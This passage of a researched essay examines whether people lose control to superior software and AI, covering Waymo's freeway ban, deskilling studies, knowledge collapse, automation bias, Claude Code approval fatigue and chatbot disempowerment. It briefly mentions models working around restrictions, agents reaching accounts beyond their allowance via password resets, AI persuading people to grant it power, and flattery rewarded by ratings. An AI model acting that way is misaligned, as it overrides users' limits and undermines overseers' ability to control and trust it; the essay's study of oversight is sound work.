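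Somebody also has to decide between systems that disagree. The Lean checkers needed no judge, because each gave a definite answer to the same exact question and all the answers agreed. For most advice, the judge would be a person or another AI. If a person judging between the two systems whose errors are unrelated chooses correctly 57.6% of the time, as the participants did after a debate, she reaches the right answer on 95.7% of questions, compared with 95% if she had followed one system. A second AI would therefore be useful mainly as a warning that something needs a closer look, which helps only if people have the time and means to take one.

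An AI judge might choose better, but it would then have real authority over every disputed question. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 79.0%. People can run such tests on questions with known answers before they appoint an AI as judge. But they have no answer key for a choice between values, and several AI systems might make the same choice only because their developers had trained them in similar ways.

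## Have people lost control to the superior software they already use?

For decades, people have used software that far outperforms them, and few would say that it rules them. An AI Impacts page lists this as the key counterargument to the argument from inferiority. According to the page, written mainly by Katja Grace, humans "do not generally seem to become disempowered by possession of software" much better than they are, even when it makes many choices on their behalf.

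The objection is to the step from AI making most decisions to humans losing control. It covers only software that people possess and that carries out their will, so someone who fears advanced AI could accept it and reply that advanced AI would not stay in anyone's possession. But if existing cases support the objection, being outclassed by software is not enough by itself to make people lose control.

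### From calculators to feeds

Control over software depends on who sets its goal, who can tell when it fails, and who can stop using it without losing too much. These vary widely among familiar kinds of software.

| Software | Who sets the goal | Who can see it fail | Who can stop using it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The user | The user, by estimating or redoing the sum | The user, who loses a little time |
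| Chess or Go engine | The rules of the game | Anyone who sees it lose, though few can fault a single move | The player, who prepares less well than rivals |
| Route planner | The driver picks the destination, and the company decides what counts as a good route | The driver, who notices a traffic jam but not a better road she never took | The driver, who is sometimes late |
| Autopilot | The pilots and the airline | The pilots, if they are watching the instruments | The pilots, at once, if they can still fly by hand |
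| Feed that ranks posts | The company that runs it | The company, in part, while users can't see what the feed left out | Any user, who may lose touch with people who stay |

Calculators fit the objection best, but they test it weakly because they don't make choices. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares someone who can multiply in her head with someone who needs a calculator. The first will multiply more often and may buy cheaper groceries as a result, but for a large financial decision the second will fetch the calculator and do just as well. By analogy, AI agents might be far ahead of people on quick tasks but only slightly ahead of people with good tools on important ones. This looks less likely than it did in 2022, because AI systems now carry out long chains of reasoning themselves, whereas a calculator performs one step and leaves the person to plan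 the rest.

Chess is a more mixed case. Engines have outplayed the best humans since about 1997, yet people still run the tournaments, write the rules and hold the titles. They keep this role partly by banning engines during play. Where the rules allow engines, as in international correspondence chess, competition pushes players to follow them, because a player who regularly overruled a strong engine would soon lose.

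Navigation apps leave drivers in control of their journeys but can take some control from other people. In 2018 Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of streets to most outside drivers at rush hour because the apps were sending commuters through them. Residents had not chosen the apps and could not switch them off, so they had to act through their local government. A court later struck down the restrictions.

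Social media feeds are evidence against the objection, at least for their users. The company chooses what the ranking should achieve, often more time or activity on its site, and users may never learn what they missed. One person can easily leave, but she misses out if her friends stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues put a dollar value on this loss among US students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, the students wanted to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed, but they were willing to pay to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Each student could quit, but none could alone make everyone else leave too, which many of them would have preferred.

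It is less clear how much feeds influence what people think. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and opinions in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Over three months around the 2020 US election, these users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. The experiment could not test the effects of changing everyone's feed, or of a change lasting many years. It does show that Meta could turn its ranking off. A feed can therefore weaken its users' control while leaving power with the people who run the company.

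People have less control over a feed than over a chess engine, even though the feed is no cleverer, because someone else sets the feed's goal and leaving is hard. This supports Grace's claim that superiority alone does not disempower people, but it also means that people could lose control to software that does not badly outmatch them.

### Driverless cars

AI Impacts illustrates the argument from inferiority with driving. It suggests that human control of a car may soon become disadvantageous and rare, and that the same may happen to every use of human judgement. The most advanced test so far is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, with software making every driving decision. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)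 describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles blocking Interstate 280, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. It then stopped using freeways elsewhere too, but continued rides on ordinary streets. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

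To stop the cars, the officials only had to see that they were entering closed lanes and have the power to act. They did not need to drive better than the software or understand how it worked. Their power came from rules made in advance. Companies need a state permit to run driverless cars, and a California State Assembly paper notes that Cruise had already lost its permits. Nobody in an office could brake for each car, but a newer power lets emergency officials clear an area, such as the street around a fire. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that they can tell a company to direct its fleet out of the area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars stay may have its permit restricted or suspended.

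Permits give California better control over where Waymo's cars go than over how they drive. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after cars drove into construction zones in May. Waymo made changes and recalled nearly 4,000 cars, but the problem returned in November. The state could keep the cars off freeways, but it still relied on Waymo to fix the software so that they recognised closed lanes.

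Banning software that is safer than the alternative can also lead to more deaths. If a ban moved ten million miles of travel from Waymo to human drivers, and the crash rates in the independent study applied, there would be about 28 more crashes. Those rates may not hold on freeways, and they exclude the danger to construction workers. But as the software improves, a regulator will give up more by banning it, and a ban will be harder to defend.

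The ban also caused fairly little disruption, because most Californians can still drive or find someone who does. If nearly all trips were driverless and few people had kept their licences, the same order could keep many people from getting to work, including hospital staff. The software did not hide its failures or lobby the DMV to lift the ban, and anyone could see that a car should not enter a closed lane. Waymo is therefore good evidence that software can make every decision of a certain kind without governing, but much weaker evidence that this holds for systems that people depend on and whose mistakes they can't recognise.

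### How advanced AI might differ

Grace has a broader reason to doubt that superior software would take power. Intelligence does not seem to bring much power by itself. Elephants do not rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Humans are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and cooperate, and a person's power also depends on money, allies and rights. AI systems can learn from the same stock of knowledge, but people may deny them money, allies and rights. For example, an AI does not grow richer by working if its owners collect all the pay.

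Her argument is mainly about AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over the world. Advanced AI might differ from a calculator in kind as well as in degree.

Most existing software is narrow. A person who loses to a chess engine can still judge whether her bank has made a mistake. If one system advised her on money, health and politics, and was better than her at all three, she would have no area of strength from which to judge it. General systems are also harder to test, because people use them in ways nobody anticipated. Even narrow systems can pass tests for the wrong reason. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe a tool meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing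 but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Advanced AI could also help people choose their goals. A route planner needs a destination, but someone can ask an AI where she should live. Grace describes a range of systems for controlling a room's temperature, starting with a thermostat. A more ambitious system might also control the windows, and an extreme one might build a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at exactly 68°F. Grace thinks customers would often prefer systems well short of that extreme because they want the goal achieved without drastic side effects, though such systems would still have some choice about how far to go.

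It also matters how long software runs before someone reviews what it has done. A calculator finishes in an instant, and its user decides what happens next. An agent that runs a business for a year can sign contracts, build up savings and make other people depend on it before its owner looks closely. Grace points out that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to train AI to pursue very distant goals. But an agent pursuing a one-year goal has enough time to make commitments that are hard to undo.

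The comparison with existing software has a serious gap, because a calculator can't persuade its owner to keep using it, whereas advanced AI may be able to. People can't rely on their ability to stop a system that can change whether they want to. Richard Ngo, quoted by AI Impacts, sees an early sign of AI's persuasive power in the romantic attachments that many people feel towards chatbots such as Replika. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing and cannot vote but argue so movingly for their own interests that people are always at risk of handing them power.

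The last difference is that people might find no higher task to move to if machines come to do nearly all productive work, as Christiano expects. When machines took over arithmetic, people moved on to deciding what to calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to find a higher task again, and think that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Their forecast covers AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but they reject the usual idea of superintelligence and say they do not know what would come later. Supervising AI would give people control only if they could recognise its mistakes.

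### Agents that spend money and send email

Some of these differences already exist in products. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web without waiting for a request, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

These agents are general enough to handle shopping, travel and correspondence, which used to require separate programs. They also help choose goals in a small way, since an agent that acts without a request has to decide what its user would want. If an agent notices a cheap flight and suggests a holiday, the user makes the final choice, but the idea came from the agent. Language models can be highly persuasive in conversation, and an agent with an email account can try to persuade other people as well as its user.

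Personal agents have less power over long periods, and by the tests used for other software they are still much closer to route planners than to rulers. An agent can run for months, but its user can disconnect it at any time and do her own shopping. She also still makes many higher-level decisions, such as what to spend her money on.

The main weakness is that users may not realise how much they have handed over. Suppose someone lets an agent spend $200 a month and read her email. Many websites reset forgotten passwords by emailing a link, so the agent may be able to get into accounts worth far more than $200. Anthropic has reported models working around restrictions, so she should not rely on telling the agent to stay out of those accounts. Giving the agent a separate email account would protect her better, but it would also make the agent less useful, so many people will be tempted to skip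 this precaution.

### Can people go back?

The right to switch software off gives people little control if nobody can do its job. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand. They had little training in doing so at high altitude. They put the plane into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

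Medicine offers a more systematic test. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

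The drop suggests that the doctors had got worse at spotting adenomas unaided, but the study was not randomised. The patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers adjusted for several differences, but others may remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

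A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors after they stopped using AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Among inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

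Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But their margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a lasting fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

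AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. In all three studies, doctors still handled the instrument and made the diagnosis. The results provide little evidence about jobs that software does from start to finish, where nobody gets any practice.

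Go players have improved since AI overtook them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of their decisions had stayed roughly level for 66 years. It began to rise after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other leading players in 2017. Their decisions improved even when the researchers left out moves that matched the AI's, so the players were not simply copying it.

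*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that Go players improved little after AlphaGo's debut alone. Clear gains came once they had open-source engines and tools for analysing positions, mainly in the first 50 moves of a game. Players seem to have learned by exploring an engine's reasoning at home, which they couldn't do just by watching it win. Unlike an office worker whose employer lets her use AI all day, they also had a strong reason to learn, since they would have to play their next match without the engine.

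Even the improved players can't beat the best engines. They can still play without AI, but they aren't skilled enough to overrule it reliably.

### When good advice erodes shared knowledge

People might also lose the ability to go back because society stops producing knowledge that everyone needs. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how accurate AI advice could cause this. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand how shares work and how much risk she can afford. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful.

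When people study their own problems, they add a little to general knowledge. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. The post mostly benefits strangers, so she gives that benefit little weight when deciding how hard to work. If an AI agent solves her problem directly, she learns and contributes less. Meanwhile, new diseases and technologies keep making old knowledge obsolete.

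A simplified version with invented numbers shows how knowledge could collapse. Let *G* be the stock of general knowledge. Each year a tenth of it becomes obsolete and people's learning adds 10 units, so it settles at 100. AI advice already provides a share *a* of the benefit that a person would get from learning, and learning costs her effort worth 20. She keeps learning only if

*G × (1 − a) > 20*

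If AI provides half the benefit, people keep learning as long as *G* is above 40, so the stock stays at 100. If AI provides 85%, *G* would have to be above 133, so everyone stops learning and the stock shrinks by a tenth each year. People make better decisions at first, but the AI's advice becomes less useful as the general knowledge needed to apply it disappears.

After ten years, *G* is about 35. Going back to the weaker AI would no longer help, because people using it would start learning again only if *G* were above 40. A complete ban on AI would still work, since without AI people learn whenever *G* is above 20. One year of learning would raise *G* to about 41, enough to bring the weaker AI back safely. MIT describes a similar two-stage remedy, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. In this example, a ban after 16 years would come too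 late.

The collapse depends on AI passing a certain level of accuracy and on people sharply reducing their own effort in response. If compulsory training kept adding 3 units a year, *G* would settle at 30, and a ban could still revive learning. If better sharing of knowledge meant that people's learning added 15 units a year instead of 10, *G* would settle at 150, and people would keep learning even with the stronger AI.

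*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. It also points to a long history of similar alarms about earlier technologies and calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible. A cap on accuracy does seem politically infeasible, because it would require governments to make people's advice worse today for the sake of knowledge they might need later.

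Another of its criticisms is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. MIT's summary says that collapse is less likely if AI does produce it, but that public knowledge will still erode unless AI adds a great deal. AI has begun to produce general knowledge in mathematics, though people will need time to understand the results well enough to use them. The summary cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as suggestive evidence of erosion. The drop in posts fits the model, but it doesn't show that programmers know less.

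*Cognitive Debt* (2026) extends the same reasoning to the ability to check AI. Everyone benefits from living among people who can spot AI's mistakes and train the next generation, but each person who stops practising bears only a small part of the loss. How much people practise depends partly on what their institutions reward. Go tournaments still reward unaided play, and airlines and hospitals could similarly test pilots and doctors regularly without the software.

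## Do people who approve AI decisions still make them?

Practising without AI preserves people's judgement, but it protects their control only if they use that judgement when an AI is advising them. Many organisations have an AI recommend and a person approve, and they count the result as the person's decision. But the person may be approving whatever the AI recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

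*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two mistakes people make when they rely on a machine. They make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. A radiologist might send a healthy patient for a biopsy because the software highlighted a harmless shadow, or overlook a tumour because the software highlighted nothing. A record of accepted and rejected advice would not reveal the missed tumour, because the software gave no advice to accept or reject.

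Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Someone who accepts 99% of the advice from an AI that is right 99% of the time may therefore be deciding well. We can learn little from an approval rate until we know which advice was wrong and whether the person accepted it.

### Three reviewers, one approval rate

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Three officials each review the whole batch, and each overrules 50 decisions.

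| Reviewer | Wrong decisions overruled (of 100) | Right decisions overruled (of 900) | Claims decided correctly in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Anna | 45 | 5 | 940 |
| Clara | 20 | 30 | 890 |
| Ben | 5 | 45 | 860 |

All three officials approve 95% of the AI's decisions. Ben overrules 5% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, so he would do as well by choosing 50 files at random. Clara has some ability to tell them apart, since she overrules 20% of the wrong decisions and only about 3% of the right ones. But because right decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, she still overrules more right decisions than wrong ones. To improve on this AI, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one.

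Clara makes some of the decisions, because she overrules the AI based on the merits of the claims, but the claimants would be slightly better off without her. An official who approved all 1,000 decisions without reading them would make none of them, but would do less harm than Clara or Ben.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. The doctors did not accept every AI answer, but the study's counts imply that the AI was right in about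 88% of cases, so they would have scored higher by copying it every time.

In other experiments, wrong advice did much more damage. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A hospital would probably stop using software that was wrong so often, so the experiment shows how badly trust can mislead people, but not how often this happens in practice.

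*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a lower rate among pathology experts, who judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times, which is only 7% of the assessments, but the changes still introduced more errors than they corrected.

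### Does adding a person make decisions better?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which would take an average performer to about the 41st percentile.

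The average combines two very different results, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the difference decisive. Combining people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. We would expect this from Clara's case. A reviewer who is weaker than the AI can't tell who is right when they disagree, so she often overrules the AI when it is right.

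*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks such as writing showed gains, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. This left some hope that people would work better with newer AI.

The hope looks weaker now. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure uses only 171 comparisons because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers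 at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, but the pattern fits the idea that people add most when they do something the AI does not.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors, the latest from 2026. Access to AI did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses in the first trial, but it improved their decisions about patients' care in the second and their diagnoses in the third. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI working alone in any of the three trials.

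Averages like these don't show that a person is useless in every case. An experiment that measures typical accuracy can miss the value of a reviewer who prevents one disaster in 10,000 decisions. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because researchers compare it with whichever did better alone after seeing the results, while an employer has to choose beforehand.

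If a human reviewer makes decisions less accurate, an organisation needs another reason to keep one. For example, if an AI is right 95% of the time alone and 93% of the time with a reviewer, the reviewer adds 20 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, and the reason has to be important enough to justify them. It might be that somebody must answer to the people affected, that staff need the practice, or that the decision involves a choice between values.

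Each reason calls for a different job. A person who is there to choose between values should set the policy, such as how many false accusations of fraud are acceptable for each real fraud caught, but does not need to look at every file. A person who must answer to a claimant has to understand the case well enough to explain it. Having either of them click "approve" on a stream of recommendations would serve neither purpose and would make decisions less accurate.

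### Caseworkers, judges and recruiters

People can improve on a machine's advice when they have information it lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in a US county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted how likely the child was to end up in foster care. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of those decisions.

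Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose cases came with a score, even though the teams did not investigate more families overall. The social workers did not simply pick the highest scores. They also knew what the latest caller had alleged, while the algorithm used only past records. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed the teams from searching through a family's history and let them think about what had changed. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done and concluded that the teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm.

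The evidence from courts is less encouraging. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, the court followed the software's recommendation 70% of the time. The court made mistakes about as often with the software as without it. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

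The 70% figure may overstate the software's influence, because it includes cases where the judge would have made the same decision without it. The judge's departures from its recommendations in the other 30% of cases weren't necessarily mistakes. One analysis of the trial found that the software's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judge's decisions.

Whether overruling the algorithm helps depends on who does it. A study of 62 judges, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved violence or other aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only the judges who did better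 than the algorithm identified which information was relevant.

People who choose job candidates with AI advice can easily adopt the AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. According to the University of Washington (2025), people resisted only slightly even when the bias was severe. Some followed the biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant.

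Professional recruiters in Denmark did much better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. Before searching a database of CVs, recruiters could look at an AI's suggestions or skip them. Recruiters working alone produced lists that treated men and women more equally than the AI's lists did, and recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for themselves produced the fairest lists.

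The recruiters decided when to use the AI, so the jobs they used it for may have differed in other ways from the rest. The study also measured fairness between men and women, not whether employers hired better people. Even so, it is a useful contrast with the American experiment. The Danish recruiters could search beyond the AI's suggestions and viewed an average of about 106 CVs for each job, while the American participants had five CVs and a few minutes. The Danish database also hid names, photographs and gender.

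### Clicking "approve"

People who supervise AI agents face many more decisions than a judge or recruiter does. For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user might approve 97% of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that Anthropic's *How we built Claude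 Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

An automatic check, itself an AI system, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had stopped. Using both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they were not protecting their own files, but the gap is still large. In August 2026 the company began making the automatic check the default for many subscribers, so an AI now approves most of another AI's actions.

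Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for beginners. They most commonly interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information.

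Experienced users seem to have stopped checking each action beforehand and instead stepped in when the work went wrong. This gives them more control than clicking "approve" without reading, as long as they notice problems in time and can undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for outside developers were irreversible. However, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are harder to spot.

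Users pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a larger decision. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Nobody has reported whether those rejections led to better software. But a user who approves every action may still control what matters to her by challenging the plan.

### When people hand over their own judgement

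Outside work, many people now ask AI about their health, their relationships and what they ought to do. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The study counts three things as disempowering: false beliefs, value judgements that are not truly a person's own, and actions that conflict with the person's values.

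The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, against her own values. Or she might know the facts and what she values but be short of time, and send the authorities an AI-written comment that misstates her view.

A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical questions. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For example, a conversation is rated mild for distorting beliefs if the AI fails to correct a minor error, and severe if it confirms a delusion. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were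 within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those on software.

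The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending relationships. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it. These figures probably miss many cases, since people seldom return to a chatbot to report a regret, and some never realise anything went wrong.

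In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had come to regret an action or a judgement. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could end up rewarding flattery. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

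The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who becomes more dependent over months. The AI ratings are also rough. The study gives a reasonable idea of which subjects carry the most risk, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

Deference to AI in personal matters is only weak evidence of who governs a society. A man who lets an AI write his love letters gives up some control over his own life, but that doesn't affect public decisions such as the tax rate.

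Individual deference to AI matters more for government when many people ask the same system about public questions. Suppose a town of 100,000 voters holds a vote on clearing a forest, and 5,000 of them consult the same AI. If they would otherwise have split evenly, but 4,000 vote in favour because of its advice, the margin changes by 3,000 votes. If each had consulted a different human adviser, many of the advisers' errors would have cancelled out. The AI could decide a close vote, but it would not govern the town, because the other 95,000 votes still count and anyone can ignore its advice next time.

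### What makes review real?

A reviewer needs time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and no reason to fear refusing. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Giving people more time does not necessarily make them more sceptical. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave up correct views for wrong advice about as often as experts who were not, though the rushed experts made larger errors. The number of decisions may matter as much as the time spent on each. Claude Code's testers could read a command in seconds, but they became less likely to refuse a dangerous one as they received more requests. Asking a person about ten important actions may therefore protect her better than asking her about 500 routine ones, provided something reliable picks out the ten.

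There is stronger evidence that independent information helps reviewers check an AI. The social workers knew about the latest allegation, and the Danish recruiters could search for other candidates. The doctors whom Chanda and colleagues tested could check the AI's sources, but the AI had chosen those sources. In some cases, the doctor had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who sees only the evidence an AI picked is not checking the AI independently.

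Employers can also ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces excessive reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the doctors in that experiment had also written down their own answers first. It also takes time, which removes much of the saving that led the employer to use AI. As a compromise, employers could hide the AI's recommendation in a random tenth of cases to check whether reviewers still form their own views.

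The authority to refuse is necessary, but it achieves little by itself. Claude Code's users could always refuse. The social workers could ignore the score, and their results were good, but the trial did not compare them with workers who had to follow it.

A reviewer may also hesitate to overrule the AI because refusing is risky for her personally. She can blame the software if she approves a wrong decision, but a wrong refusal is her mistake alone. Suppose her employer blames her three times as much for a wrong refusal as for a wrong approval. To protect herself, she should overrule the AI only when she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong, so she would approve a decision even if she were 70% sure it was wrong. If her employer blamed her equally for both errors, the threshold would fall to 50%.

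Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may know too little to tell good advice from bad. Planting known mistakes, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, would reveal this. An employer would also have to count how often reviewers overrule sound advice, because otherwise Ben could pass the test by refusing everything.

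## Could AI govern while people hold every office?

Cabinets, parliaments and courts usually decide as groups, so a single reviewer's habits are weak evidence of who controls a government. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of the American research institute RAND propose a way to measure this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

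The model is built on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle the group's choice, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

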